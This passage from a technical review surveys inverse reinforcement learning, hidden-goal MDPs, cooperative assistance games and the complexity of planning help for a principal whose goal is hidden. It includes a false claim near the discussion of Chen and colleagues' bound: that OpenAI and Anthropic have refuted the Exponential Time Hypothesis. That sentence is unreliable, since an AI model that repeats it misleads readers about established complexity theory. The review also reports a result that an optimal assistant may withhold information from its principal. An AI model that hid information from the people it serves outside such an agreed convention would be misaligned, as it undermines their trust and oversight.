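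Observing the principal in several environments can help, but only if the assistant assumes a model of how the principal chooses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that the recovered reward is guaranteed to transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The reward doesn't have to be fully identified. The guarantee still depends on the assumed model of choice, because no set of environments can distinguish a planner that perfectly maximizes a reward from one that perfectly minimizes its negative.

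### Assuming a family of errors

The assistant might instead know what kind of error the principal makes, but not how severe it is. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies simulated users with imperfect memories. A user looks at an object in one room of a T-shaped maze, then has to walk to the arm that contains a matching object. At every step, each stored memory of the object has a fixed chance of being erased. The user plans well given these lapses. When the chance of erasure was 40%, users learned to look at the object for longer, and when it was 70%, they sometimes went back to check. Users with no memory didn't look at the object and turned at random.

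The assistant watches the user's actions and estimates the chance of forgetting. Exact inference is intractable because the assistant must consider every way the user's memories might have decayed. With $|S|$ states and $t$ steps, the computation grows like $|S|^t\, t!$. Zhu and colleagues instead track a limited number of sampled memories, so the computation for each update is proportional to $t|S|$ times the number of samples. After 100 steps, the average error in this estimate was 0.0087.

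In another simulation, an assistant learned to use these estimates. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful users, and told the most forgetful ones which way to go.

This task was easier than most preference inference. The assistant knew the maze, the type of memory loss, and that the chance of forgetting was one of 11 values. It also knew what the users wanted. Without that knowledge, if a user turned at random, the assistant couldn't have told from that behavior whether the user had no memory or remembered the object perfectly and liked both arms equally.

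A model of errors can also be too coarse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about systems trained on people's judgments of their outputs, criticises methods that assign one level of rationality to a whole scenario. If a question tends to trigger a bias, these methods discount every answer to it, including answers from people who avoided the bias.

Even a correct and complete model of the principal's errors may leave ambiguity about what the principal wants. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who judge an AI system's behaviour from partial observations, and defines the ambiguity that remains when we know exactly how they form their beliefs. For example, suppose two principals rate trips from a summary that leaves out layovers, and both assume that each trip has a one-hour layover. One values every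 trip at 9, and the other values a trip at 10 minus its layover in hours. Both would rate every trip 9, so the assistant can't tell from their ratings which of them would mind a six-hour wait.

### Looking inside the principal

Evidence about what a principal wants can come from sources other than behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation, the two motives correspond to exactly opposite rewards.

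If Alice were a computer program and we knew what its variables stood for, we could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. It is much harder to work out what the activity in a human brain stands for.

Even an agent's complete program may not determine what the agent wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button but switches to a second if an outsider presses a third. We could say that the agent wants to press the first button and the outsider is interfering, or that it wants to press whichever button the outsider has selected. Both descriptions fit the whole program.

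### When there is no preference to find

All of these methods assume that the principal has a reward function. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) considers principals who have no settled preference between some options. Suppose a principal is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. The options are incommensurable if the principal neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

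The small improvement test separates incommensurable options from equal ones. Suppose Lisbon becomes €20 cheaper. If the two holidays had been equally good, the principal would now prefer Lisbon, so if the principal still has no preference, the holidays were incommensurable. No reward function can represent incommensurability, because it assigns each option a number, and if two numbers aren't equal, one is larger.

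Wang argues that incommensurability makes inference from choices unreliable. A principal who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or started with no preference and formed one by thinking it over, and the choice looks the same in each case. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms for particular roles instead of with preferences, but Wang replies that such norms can also leave options incommensurable. Surveys could offer "incommensurable" as an answer, though Wang doubts that most respondents could reliably distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty.

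An assistant could run the small improvement test by asking the principal whether a €20 discount would settle the choice. If the principal says no, that is some evidence that they are not indifferent. But a principal who has a preference and is unsure what it is might also say no. A minority of philosophers hold that all hard choices are like this, so there is always a preference to discover, but Wang rejects this view.

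Wang suggests representing the principal by several reward functions, each with a different but acceptable set of weights. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. With weights of 0.55 on cost and 0.45 on architecture, Lisbon wins by 6.65 to 6.35. If we swap the weights, Barcelona wins by the same margin. The two reward functions rank the cities differently, so the assistant classifies the choice as hard. The choice is still hard if Lisbon's cost score rises to 8.2, but at 9 Lisbon ranks first under both reward functions.

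It is easy to compute whether all the acceptable sets of weights favour the same holiday. Even if they include every set within some linear limits, a linear program can check this. The feasible reward set also contains many reward functions, but an assistant using it assumes that one of them is correct and that more evidence might reveal it. In Wang's proposal, several reward functions remain acceptable even when the assistant knows everything about the principal.

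The assistant still has to find out which weights are acceptable, and the principal's choices may not show this. A principal who chooses Lisbon one year and Barcelona the next, under the same conditions, may have no settled preference, or may have a clear one and have made a mistake in one of the two years.

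## How hard is it to help someone whose goal is hidden?

An assistant can often help before it knows what the principal wants. If a principal is about to save a file in one of eight folders, and six are inside "Travel", opening "Travel" will probably save a click. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied how hard it is to choose such actions well. They assume the assistant knows exactly how the principal behaves under each possible goal, including the principal's errors. They also assume this behaviour is fixed, which excludes principals who adapt to what the assistant seems to believe.

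### One MDP for each goal

Their model is the hidden-goal MDP. The principal starts with a goal drawn from a finite list $G$ with known probabilities, and keeps it throughout the task. The principal and the assistant take turns acting. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, but only the principal knows the goal. For every state and goal, the model specifies how likely the principal is to take each action, where each action leads, and what reward it earns. The principal doesn't have to act optimally. The assistant tries to maximise the expected total reward over a limited number of steps.

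If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, because it could predict the probabilities of the principal's responses to each of its actions. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a collection of MDPs with the same states, one for each goal. The assistant starts in one of them without knowing which.

Inferring the goal is easy in this model, so any difficulty must come from planning. After each action by the principal, the assistant can update its belief by Bayes' rule in time proportional to the number of possible goals. Goals described by $k$ yes/no features can number $2^k$, but the input lists each one, so their number never exceeds the size of the input.

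Some planning questions are also easier than in a general POMDP, because the hidden part of the state never changes. For example, deciding whether a policy can reach a target with probability 1, with no time limit, is EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) proves that a broader version of this problem is only PSPACE-complete when all that is hidden is which of several MDPs is the real one.

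### Why choosing the best help is PSPACE-complete

Fern and colleagues proved that, with a limited number of steps, deciding whether an assistant can achieve a given expected reward in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a deterministic outcome. The same problem is PSPACE-complete for general POMDPs, so a fixed goal doesn't lower the complexity class.

The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can go through the possible sequences of moves one at a time, storing only the current sequence and a running total for each step. The search may still take exponential time.

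The hardness proof starts from a quantified Boolean formula, such as

$$\forall x_1 \exists x_2 \forall x_3 \cdots \exists x_n\; (C_1 \land C_2 \land \cdots \land C_m).$$

The formula is true if for every value of $x_1$ there is a value of $x_2$ such that for every value of $x_3$, and so on, all the clauses are true. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In the reduction, each clause becomes a possible goal, and all goals are equally likely. The principal sets the "for every" variables by tossing a coin, whatever their goal is, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables. When all the variables have values, the assistant earns 1 if the principal's goal clause is true, and 0 otherwise.

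For example, suppose the principal tosses a coin to book an outward journey for the morning or the evening, and the assistant then books the return. The principal wants either at least one morning journey or at least one evening journey, and the assistant doesn't know which. If $x$ means a morning outward journey and $y$ means a morning return, the formula is

$$\forall x \exists y\; (x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y).$$

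The assistant can satisfy both possible goals by booking the return for the other time of day, so its expected reward is 1. If it had to book before the principal, either choice would be certain to satisfy one goal, but satisfying the other would depend on the coin flip, so the expected reward would be 3/4.

If the formula is true, the assistant can respond to the coin tosses so that every clause is true however they land, and it earns 1 whatever the goal is. If the formula is false, every plan leaves at least one clause false after some sequence of tosses. That clause might be the goal, so the expected reward is less than 1. A fast way to tell whether the assistant can achieve an expected reward of 1 would therefore be a fast way to tell whether the formula is true.

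The assistant can see whether the goal's clause is true yet, but this doesn't help. Once the clause is true, the assistant has succeeded. Until then, it learns only that the goal is one of the clauses that the choices so far haven't satisfied, which it can assume when it makes its plan.

Finding help that is slightly less than the best possible is still hard. In this construction, the expected reward is the expected share of clauses that end up true. In some formulas the assistant sets every variable, so by Håstad's theorem no efficient method can guarantee a fixed share above seven eighths of the best achievable reward, unless P = NP. In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that approximating the value of the same game against an opponent who moves at random is PSPACE-hard if the approximation must be close enough.

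### Are the hard cases realistic?

Fern and colleagues call the hidden-goal MDPs in their proof "quite pathological" compared with those likely to arise in practice. The principal in the proof acts at random, with the same probabilities whatever their goal, so their actions reveal practically nothing about it until it is too late to use the information. In practice, most people who want a folder click toward it, which gives an assistant evidence of their goal before they reach it.

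The proof also depends on the coin tosses. If the goal determined the principal's response to each situation, and the world were deterministic too, each goal would lead to just one course of events under any given plan. With eight goals, a plan would need at most eight branches, so we could check it quickly and the problem would be in NP. Michael Littman showed in 1996 that planning in deterministic POMDPs is NP-complete.

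Randomness has the same effect when the assistant has no probabilities for the goals and wants to do as well as possible under the worst one. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs with several possible environments, which can represent goals because their rewards may differ. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) showed that it is NP-complete when everything is deterministic.

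The assistant may have to choose at random to get the best guarantee. In an example by Brice and colleagues with two environments, tossing a coin between the two environments' best actions guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Tossing a coin between two other actions guarantees 0.75, although neither is the best in either environment. For $n$ environments, randomising among at most $n$ fixed plans is always enough to get the best guarantee.

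*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) bears on the case where the principal's actions do reveal the goal. It studies a close relative of the hidden-goal MDP, in which the $L$ possible MDPs share a reward function but have different transition probabilities. The paper assumes that, for every state and action, any two of these MDPs have next-state distributions that differ by at least $\delta$ in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. This makes the MDPs easy to tell apart, and the chance of identifying the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of steps observed.

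Their algorithm plans in full for an initial period, then acts as if the most likely MDP were the real one. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward in time

$$(SA)^{2\delta^{-2}\log(L/\varepsilon)},$$

times a polynomial. When $\delta$ is fixed, this is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only logarithmically. But the exponent is about 41 for eight MDPs with $\delta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so even with ten states and two actions the formula gives more than $10^{50}$ steps. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in every quantity, including $1/\delta$ and $1/\varepsilon$, unless P = NP. Their nearly matching lower bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted.

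Informative behaviour therefore makes planning easier, but it isn't enough to make it practical. It also matters what the assistant's actions can do.

### Help that does no harm

In a general hidden-goal MDP, the principal may act so badly without help that their actions reveal little about their goal, the principal may ignore useful help, and the assistant's actions may make things worse. All three are unusual in everyday assistance, and Fern and colleagues defined a narrower model, the helper-action MDP, that excludes them.

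In this model, each of the principal's actions has a matching helper action, such as opening a door before the principal walks through it. In each state, each goal has a set of acceptable actions. If the assistant offers help with an acceptable action, the principal takes that action and the assistant earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise the principal takes an acceptable action instead, the assistant earns nothing, and the offer has no other effect.

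An assistant that knew the goal could make only offers that the principal accepts. Regret relative to that assistant is therefore the number of misses, meaning offers that the principal doesn't accept.

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, give autocomplete as an example of this kind of help, since a user can type past a wrong suggestion. The model fits less well if suggestions are distracting, and it doesn't fit at all if the assistant can buy a non-refundable ticket.

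Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete in general. The proof uses the same quantified formulas, but random events in the world now set the "for every" variables. The assistant offers a value for each remaining variable. The principal accepts every offer before the last, and accepts the last only if the goal's clause is true. The formula is true exactly when the assistant can guarantee that the principal accepts the last offer.

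However, even a poor plan in this construction misses only once. This suggests that an assistant could settle for less than the best policy and lose little.

### Offering what most goals would accept

A simple rule achieves this. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the principal has done so far, weights them by their original probabilities, and offers the action that is acceptable under the goals with the largest total weight. Fern and colleagues call this the coarsened posterior heuristic, because it ignores that some of the remaining goals may have made the observed actions more likely than others did. The rule is also myopic, since it does not account for how an offer might affect later steps.

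They prove that the expected number of misses is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. If $p(g)$ is the original probability of goal $g$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = \sum_g p(g)\log_2\frac{1}{p(g)}.$$

The proof shows that every miss at least halves the total weight of the remaining goals. Suppose these goals have total weight $W$, and the assistant offers action $a$ but the principal takes $b$ instead. The principal would have accepted $a$ if it had been acceptable, so this rules out every goal for which $a$ is acceptable. It also rules out every goal for which $b$ is not acceptable.

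If the goals that accept $a$ had a weight of at least $W/2$, eliminating them leaves at most $W/2$. If they had less, then the goals that accept $b$ also had less than $W/2$, because otherwise the assistant would have offered $b$. Only goals that accept $b$ can remain, so less than $W/2$ is left.

The weight starts at 1, so after $n$ misses it is at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal is always among the remaining ones, which means that $p(g) \le 2^{-n}$, or

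$$n \le \log_2\frac{1}{p(g)}.$$

Averaging this limit over all the goals gives the entropy.

With eight equally likely folders, the assistant can miss at most three times, no matter how long the task is. If the task took 1,000 steps, the principal would accept at least 997 offers.

No policy can do much better in every case. Suppose the eight folders are at the bottom of a three-level tree, and the principal must choose between two subfolders at each level. Whatever has happened so far, the target is equally likely to be in either subfolder, so every offer has a 50% chance of being wrong, and any policy misses 1.5 times on average. For $|G|$ goals, the same construction gives a lower bound of $\tfrac12\log_2|G|$, which is half the upper bound. Fern and colleagues left open the exact value between the two bounds.

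The entropy bound is natural because, as Fern and Tadepalli note, the principal would have to convey about that much information just to tell the assistant their goal. If one of the eight folders has probability 1/2 and the other seven are equally likely, the entropy falls from 3 bits to about 2.4. If the assistant is certain of the goal, the entropy is zero and so is the regret.

A principal with 20 yes/no wishes has one of 1,048,576 equally likely wish lists, and the bound still allows at most 20 misses. But the rule can be hard to apply to so many goals. Suppose each of the principal's past actions rules out exactly the wish lists that violate a clause about three of the wishes. The remaining goals are then the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, and to choose between offering a window seat and an aisle seat, the assistant must determine which appears in more solutions. An assistant that could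 always do this quickly could also find a solution quickly, by fixing each wish in turn to the value with more solutions. Applying the rule is therefore NP-hard when the goals are given only by a compact description such as a formula, though it is fast when they can be listed in a table.

### When the assistant has the wrong probabilities

The assistant may have only a rough idea of how likely each goal is. If it uses probabilities $q(g)$ when the true ones are $p(g)$, the halving argument still works with $q$ as the weights, so the number of misses is at most $\log_2(1/q(g))$. Averaging over the true probabilities gives

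$$\sum_g p(g)\log_2\frac{1}{q(g)} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The extra term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$, which is zero when they are equal.

Suppose all eight folders are equally likely, but the assistant gives one a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the other seven. The bound rises from 3 to about 3.46. A mistake is more serious when the assistant gives the true goal a very low probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the rule could miss nine times before the principal's behaviour made the goal clear. There is no guarantee if the assistant rules out the true goal.

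An assistant that doesn't know the probabilities can treat all the goals as equally likely. It then misses at most $\log_2|G|$ times in every case. If the bonuses differ in size, we multiply this bound by the largest bonus.

### When planning ahead is worthwhile

The number of acceptable actions the principal has in each state largely determines whether an assistant can do better than the myopic rule, and how hard it is to find out.

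| Model | What the assistant optimises | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal MDP, even in a deterministic world | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP in a deterministic world, with a bounded number of acceptable actions | Most misses possible | NP-complete |
| Helper-action MDP in a deterministic world, with one acceptable action | Most misses possible | Polynomial time |
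| Helper-action MDP with one acceptable action | Expected reward | Polynomial time, using the myopic rule |

If each goal has just one acceptable action in each state, an offer can't change what the principal does, so the assistant learns the same thing whatever it offers. Planning ahead therefore has no benefit, and Fern and colleagues prove that the myopic rule maximises the expected reward. The proof also requires random events in the world to be equally likely under all the remaining goals, which they don't state. Otherwise these events are evidence too, and the assistant should weight the goals by their full posterior probabilities instead of their original ones.

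An assistant might instead minimise the number of misses in the worst case. In a deterministic world with one acceptable action per goal, the paths to all the goals form a tree. The smallest number of misses the assistant can guarantee is the tree's rank, which is the rank of its starting point. An endpoint has rank zero, and the rank of any other point is the highest rank among its branches, plus one if two or more branches tie.

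The three-level tree with eight folders has rank 3, because the two branches have equal rank at every level. If the folders are instead arranged in a chain, so that at each level the principal either stops at a folder or continues deeper until two folders remain, the tree has rank 1. The assistant can keep offering to go deeper, and the principal will reject at most one offer, either because they want to stop or because the assistant chose the wrong folder at the end. Computing the rank takes a single pass through the tree.

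When the principal has two or more acceptable actions, the assistant's offer can influence which one they choose. Fern and Tadepalli illustrate this with a grid of rooms separated by doors, in which there may be two equally short routes to the same object. From one corner, a good first offer limits the assistant to one miss in the worst case, while first offering to open the door on the right risks two.

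Minimising the worst case is then NP-complete, even in a deterministic world where the number of acceptable actions is at most a constant $k$. The hardness proof turns each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a possible goal and has the assistant offer a value for every variable. The principal rejects an offer only if it is for the last variable in their clause and leaves that clause false. The assistant can therefore avoid all misses, whatever the goal, exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

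The problem is in NP because a good plan is small enough to check in polynomial time. For any one goal, the plan branches only after a miss, into at most $k$ branches. The best plan makes at most $\log_2|G|$ misses, so each goal has at most $k^{\log_2|G|} = |G|^{\log_2 k}$ endpoints. With eight goals and $k = 2$, there are at most eight endpoints per goal, or 64 in total. Fern and colleagues also report that minimising the expected number of misses is NP-hard in this setting, and they conjecture that this problem is also in NP.

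### Early trials with people

Fern and colleagues tested assistants based on these ideas with 12 computer science graduate students. The assistants estimated the principal's goal by Bayes' rule, then chose the action with the best average value, assuming the goal would become clear after one step. Actions that only gather information get no credit under this assumption, and the experiments didn't include any. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) extends the same assumption to principals who adapt to the assistant.

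In the first experiment, participants moved through a 7-by-7 grid of rooms to collect an object while the assistant opened doors for them. Two versions of the assistant saved 55% and 51% of the actions that the best unaided route would have taken. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. Even an assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because participants always had to open the first door themselves.

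Planning further ahead helped a little but took much more computation. In simulations based on the participants' behaviour, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62% and the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

In the second experiment, participants cooked one of eight recipes in a simulated kitchen. The two versions of the assistant saved participants 64% and 54% of their actions, and in simulations, looking ahead made no significant difference. The entropy bound doesn't apply here because participants couldn't ignore the assistant's actions. For example, if it fetched the wrong ingredient, someone had to deal with the mistake.

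The third test used 810 real requests to open or save a file, with 226 possible folders and a simulated user. With an existing program that recommended three folders once, at the start, the user needed an average of 1.37 clicks. Updating the recommendations after each click, and allowing for folders the user had never opened, reduced this to 1.23.

These results, now more than a decade old, suggest that simple rules can provide most of the benefit of assistance when there are few possible goals and the user's behaviour reveals a lot about which one they have. They are weaker evidence about assistance in general, because the designers listed every possible goal in advance, the experimenters told participants which goal to pursue, and the simulated user accepted any recommendation that shortened the path.

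## What changes when the principal and the assistant adapt to each other?

Fern and colleagues' model treats the principal as part of the environment, with habits that stay the same whatever the assistant does. A principal who knows an assistant is watching may act differently, for example by choosing an action mainly because it is easy to interpret. An assistant that expects this can learn more from each action. The principal's actions then work as a code, and the hard part is designing it. Under a standard assumption, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best achievable value, even when the principal sends one signal and the assistant makes one response.

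### Two players with one reward function

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the model now known as an assistance game, which has two players, the principal and the assistant. At the start, a state of the world and a goal are drawn at random, with probabilities that both players know. Only the principal sees the goal. At each step, both players act, see the new state and each other's actions, and receive the same reward, which depends on the goal. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

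In one example, each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the principal and each staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal first makes two items in any combination. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. A principal who ignored the assistant would make two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the principal instead makes one of each, worth 1, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. The principal gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second. One of each beats two staples whenever $51 > 92(1-\theta)$, and the same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit, so the principal should make one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A principal acting alone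 would make one of each only at 0.5.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the principal acts as if nobody were learning from them. The example shows that a principal who understands that the assistant learns this way has a reason to act differently.

### Planning for both players at once

Each player's best policy depends on the other's, so a planner has to search for both together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a POMDP with a single decision maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except the goal. Because the principal's right action depends on the goal, the coordinator gives the principal a rule that lists an action for every possible goal, and gives the assistant a single action. The principal takes the action listed for the real goal, and the coordinator uses that action to update its belief about the goal.

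The hidden part of this POMDP is small. It has one state for each combination of a world state and a goal, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current world state and the assistant's belief about the goal. But the coordinator has a huge number of options at each step. If the principal has $|A_H|$ actions, the assistant has $|A_A|$ actions and there are $|\Theta|$ possible goals, the number is

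$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A_A|.$$

With three principal actions, there are 6,561 rules for eight goals and about 3.5 billion for 20 goals. If each goal is a list of 20 yes/no wishes, even two principal actions give $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ rules. A computer can still store any one rule as a list with one entry per goal, so the problem, like the hidden-goal MDP, stays in PSPACE when the number of steps is limited.

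Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the planner doesn't have to try every rule. Their method works backwards from the last step, so when it considers what the assistant might do now, it already has plans for what could follow. Let $\sigma$ be a plan in which the assistant takes action $a_A$ and then continues with plan $v(a_H)$ if the principal has taken action $a_H$. The value of $\sigma$ in state $s$ under goal $\theta$ is

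$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s,\theta) + \gamma \max_{a_H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_A)\, \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s',\theta),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $T$ the probability of each next state. The principal knows the goal, so once the assistant's plan is fixed, we can work out the principal's best action for each goal separately. With three actions and eight goals, that means evaluating 24 options instead of 6,561 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policies are still optimal, and that the time and memory for each step of planning fall by a factor of $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$. The method also works for principals who make mistakes, if their chance of choosing each action is a known function of the actions' values.

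The test was a cooking task in which only the principal knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the task with six in 0.31 seconds.

This removes one source of exponential growth but leaves another. A plan must include a follow-up for each action the principal might take. If each player has three actions, the assistant has 3 one-step plans, $3 \times 3^3 = 81$ two-step plans and $3 \times 81^3 = 1{,}594{,}323$ three-step plans, before the method discards those that are never best. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still describes the calculation as intractable for an assistant that must plan while it works.

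In solutions to the cooking task, the principal uses its actions to signal which meal it wants. Suppose a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes, and the assistant starts with the meat. A principal who wants soup adds tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich waits a turn, because adding bread would fit both recipes. Pairs that used the optimal signals always made the right meal. When the principal cooked as if alone and the assistant inferred the recipe from its actions, pairs failed up to half the time.

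But both players have to agree on what the principal's actions signal. In simulations with four recipes, assistants trained to expect teaching made the right meal more than 90% of the time with a principal who taught. This fell to about 70% with a principal who acted optimally as if alone, and to about 40% if that principal also made errors. Malik and colleagues found some signs that people teach this way in a small pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary.

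### When the assistant has secrets too

In these games, the goal is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. In a partially observable assistance game, each player may also see parts of the world that the other can't. For example, the assistant might know which hotels are full, while the principal knows how tired they feel.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, note that these games are computationally equivalent to two-agent decentralized POMDPs, in which the agents share a reward but each must act on its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that planning for two or more such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer may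 be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

The proof uses the problem of tiling a square grid so that neighbouring tiles match. A short input can describe an enormous grid because it gives the side length in binary. The environment picks two squares at random and tells each agent the position of one. Each agent then names a tile, and they lose a point if their answers could not belong to the same valid tiling. Neither agent knows which square the other was given, so they can be sure of losing no points only if they agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid. For a grid with about a trillion squares, picking the two positions takes only 80 coin flips.

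Unlike NP-hardness, NEXP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption, because NEXP is known to be larger than P. Bernstein and colleagues expect any algorithm to need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

Much of the difficulty comes from what the agents can't tell each other. According to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), if communication is free, planning is only PSPACE-complete, because the agents can pool their observations and plan as one. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies another easier case. The problem is NP-complete if each agent's part of the world changes independently of the other's and their observations together reveal the full state.

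When communication is limited, a helpful assistant may have to hide information. Suppose only the assistant knows whether a hotel is about to close for repairs, and it can show the principal either the hotel's full reviews or just its star rating. It could show the rating alone if the hotel is about to close and the full reviews otherwise. A principal who understands this convention loses the details but learns about the closure, which matters more. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes take actions like this, even if the principal also plays optimally. They also find that an assistant may withhold information to learn about the principal's preferences from what they then choose. This second reason disappears if the principal can tell the assistant their preferences directly.

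### When one action is enough

Some assistance games are easy because every goal has its own signal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls a game action-separable if each goal has a best action that isn't best for any other goal, and if using these actions as signals loses no value. One round of reasoning about each other is then enough for both players to reach an optimal pair of policies. Finding which action signals each goal takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, given the value each action would have if the assistant knew the goal.

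In the paper's example, the players have stacked two blocks and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The assistant initially gives A a probability $b$. It assumes that the principal acts as if alone, so a principal who wants B is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If the principal puts a block at the side, the assistant's probability for A rises to

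$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For $b = 0.2$ this is only one third, so the assistant puts the last block on top. The principal cannot get shape A built, because starting on top would also spoil it.

A principal who wants B can avoid this ambiguity by starting on top, which proves that the shape is B and has no downside. If the assistant sometimes makes mistakes, but fewer as it grows more certain, a principal who wants B should always start on top. An assistant that works this out can conclude that a first block at the side means A, however unlikely A seemed at first.

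An action-separable game needs at least as many principal actions as goals. If there are more goals than actions, some goals must share a signal, and someone must choose which goals share one.

### Choosing a code when there are too few signals

*On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs* (Chu and Halpern, 2018) proves that finding the best pair of strategies for two players with the same payoff is NP-complete, even when each player moves only once. In these games, each player sees part of the outcome of a random event and then chooses an action. The problem is easy if there is only one player or if there is no random event.

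In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found exactly how well an efficient method can do in a one-round assistance game, where the principal sees the goal and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Their hardness proof uses only games in which the principal's action serves only as a signal.

Suppose a principal makes six kinds of trip, numbered 1 to 6 and all equally likely. The assistant can book one of three packages, which suit trips {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5}. A suitable package earns 1 and any other earns 0. The principal can communicate only by pressing one of two buttons.

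With two buttons, the assistant can use at most two of the packages. For each trip, the principal presses a button that leads to a suitable package, if there is one. Designing the code therefore means choosing the two packages that together suit the most trips. A greedy method first picks {2,3,4,5}, which suits four trips. Either of the others then adds only one more, for a total of five. The best choice is {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, which together suit all six.

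This is an instance of maximum coverage, the problem of choosing $k$ sets from a collection so that they cover as many elements as possible. We can also turn any maximum coverage problem into an assistance game, with a goal for each element, a response for each set and $k$ signals. A code that uses $k$ sets covering some share of the elements earns the same share of the maximum reward, and a code that earns a given share uses responses that cover at least that share of the elements. Random choices don't help, because the assistant has a deterministic best response to any signalling rule.

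The greedy method always achieves more than $1 - 1/e$ of the best coverage, or about 63%. Suppose the best $k$ sets cover $C$ elements. At every stage, at least one of those sets would close at least $1/k$ of the gap between $C$ and what the method has covered so far. After $k$ choices the remaining gap is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac1k\right)^k C < \frac{C}{e}.$$

With two signals this guarantees 75%, and the greedy code for the six trips achieves 83%. With ten signals the guarantee is 65%.

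Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that maximum coverage is NP-hard to approximate within any fixed factor above $1 - 1/e$, even when some $k$ sets cover everything. Designing a code for an assistance game is therefore just as hard to approximate. *Constrained Signaling in Auction Design* (2013) had used maximum coverage to derive the same limit for an auctioneer who can send bidders only a few different signals.

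The hard cases involve many signals. With two buttons and 1,000 packages, a computer can quickly check all 499,500 pairs of packages, but with ten buttons there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ combinations.

### Each half of the code is easy

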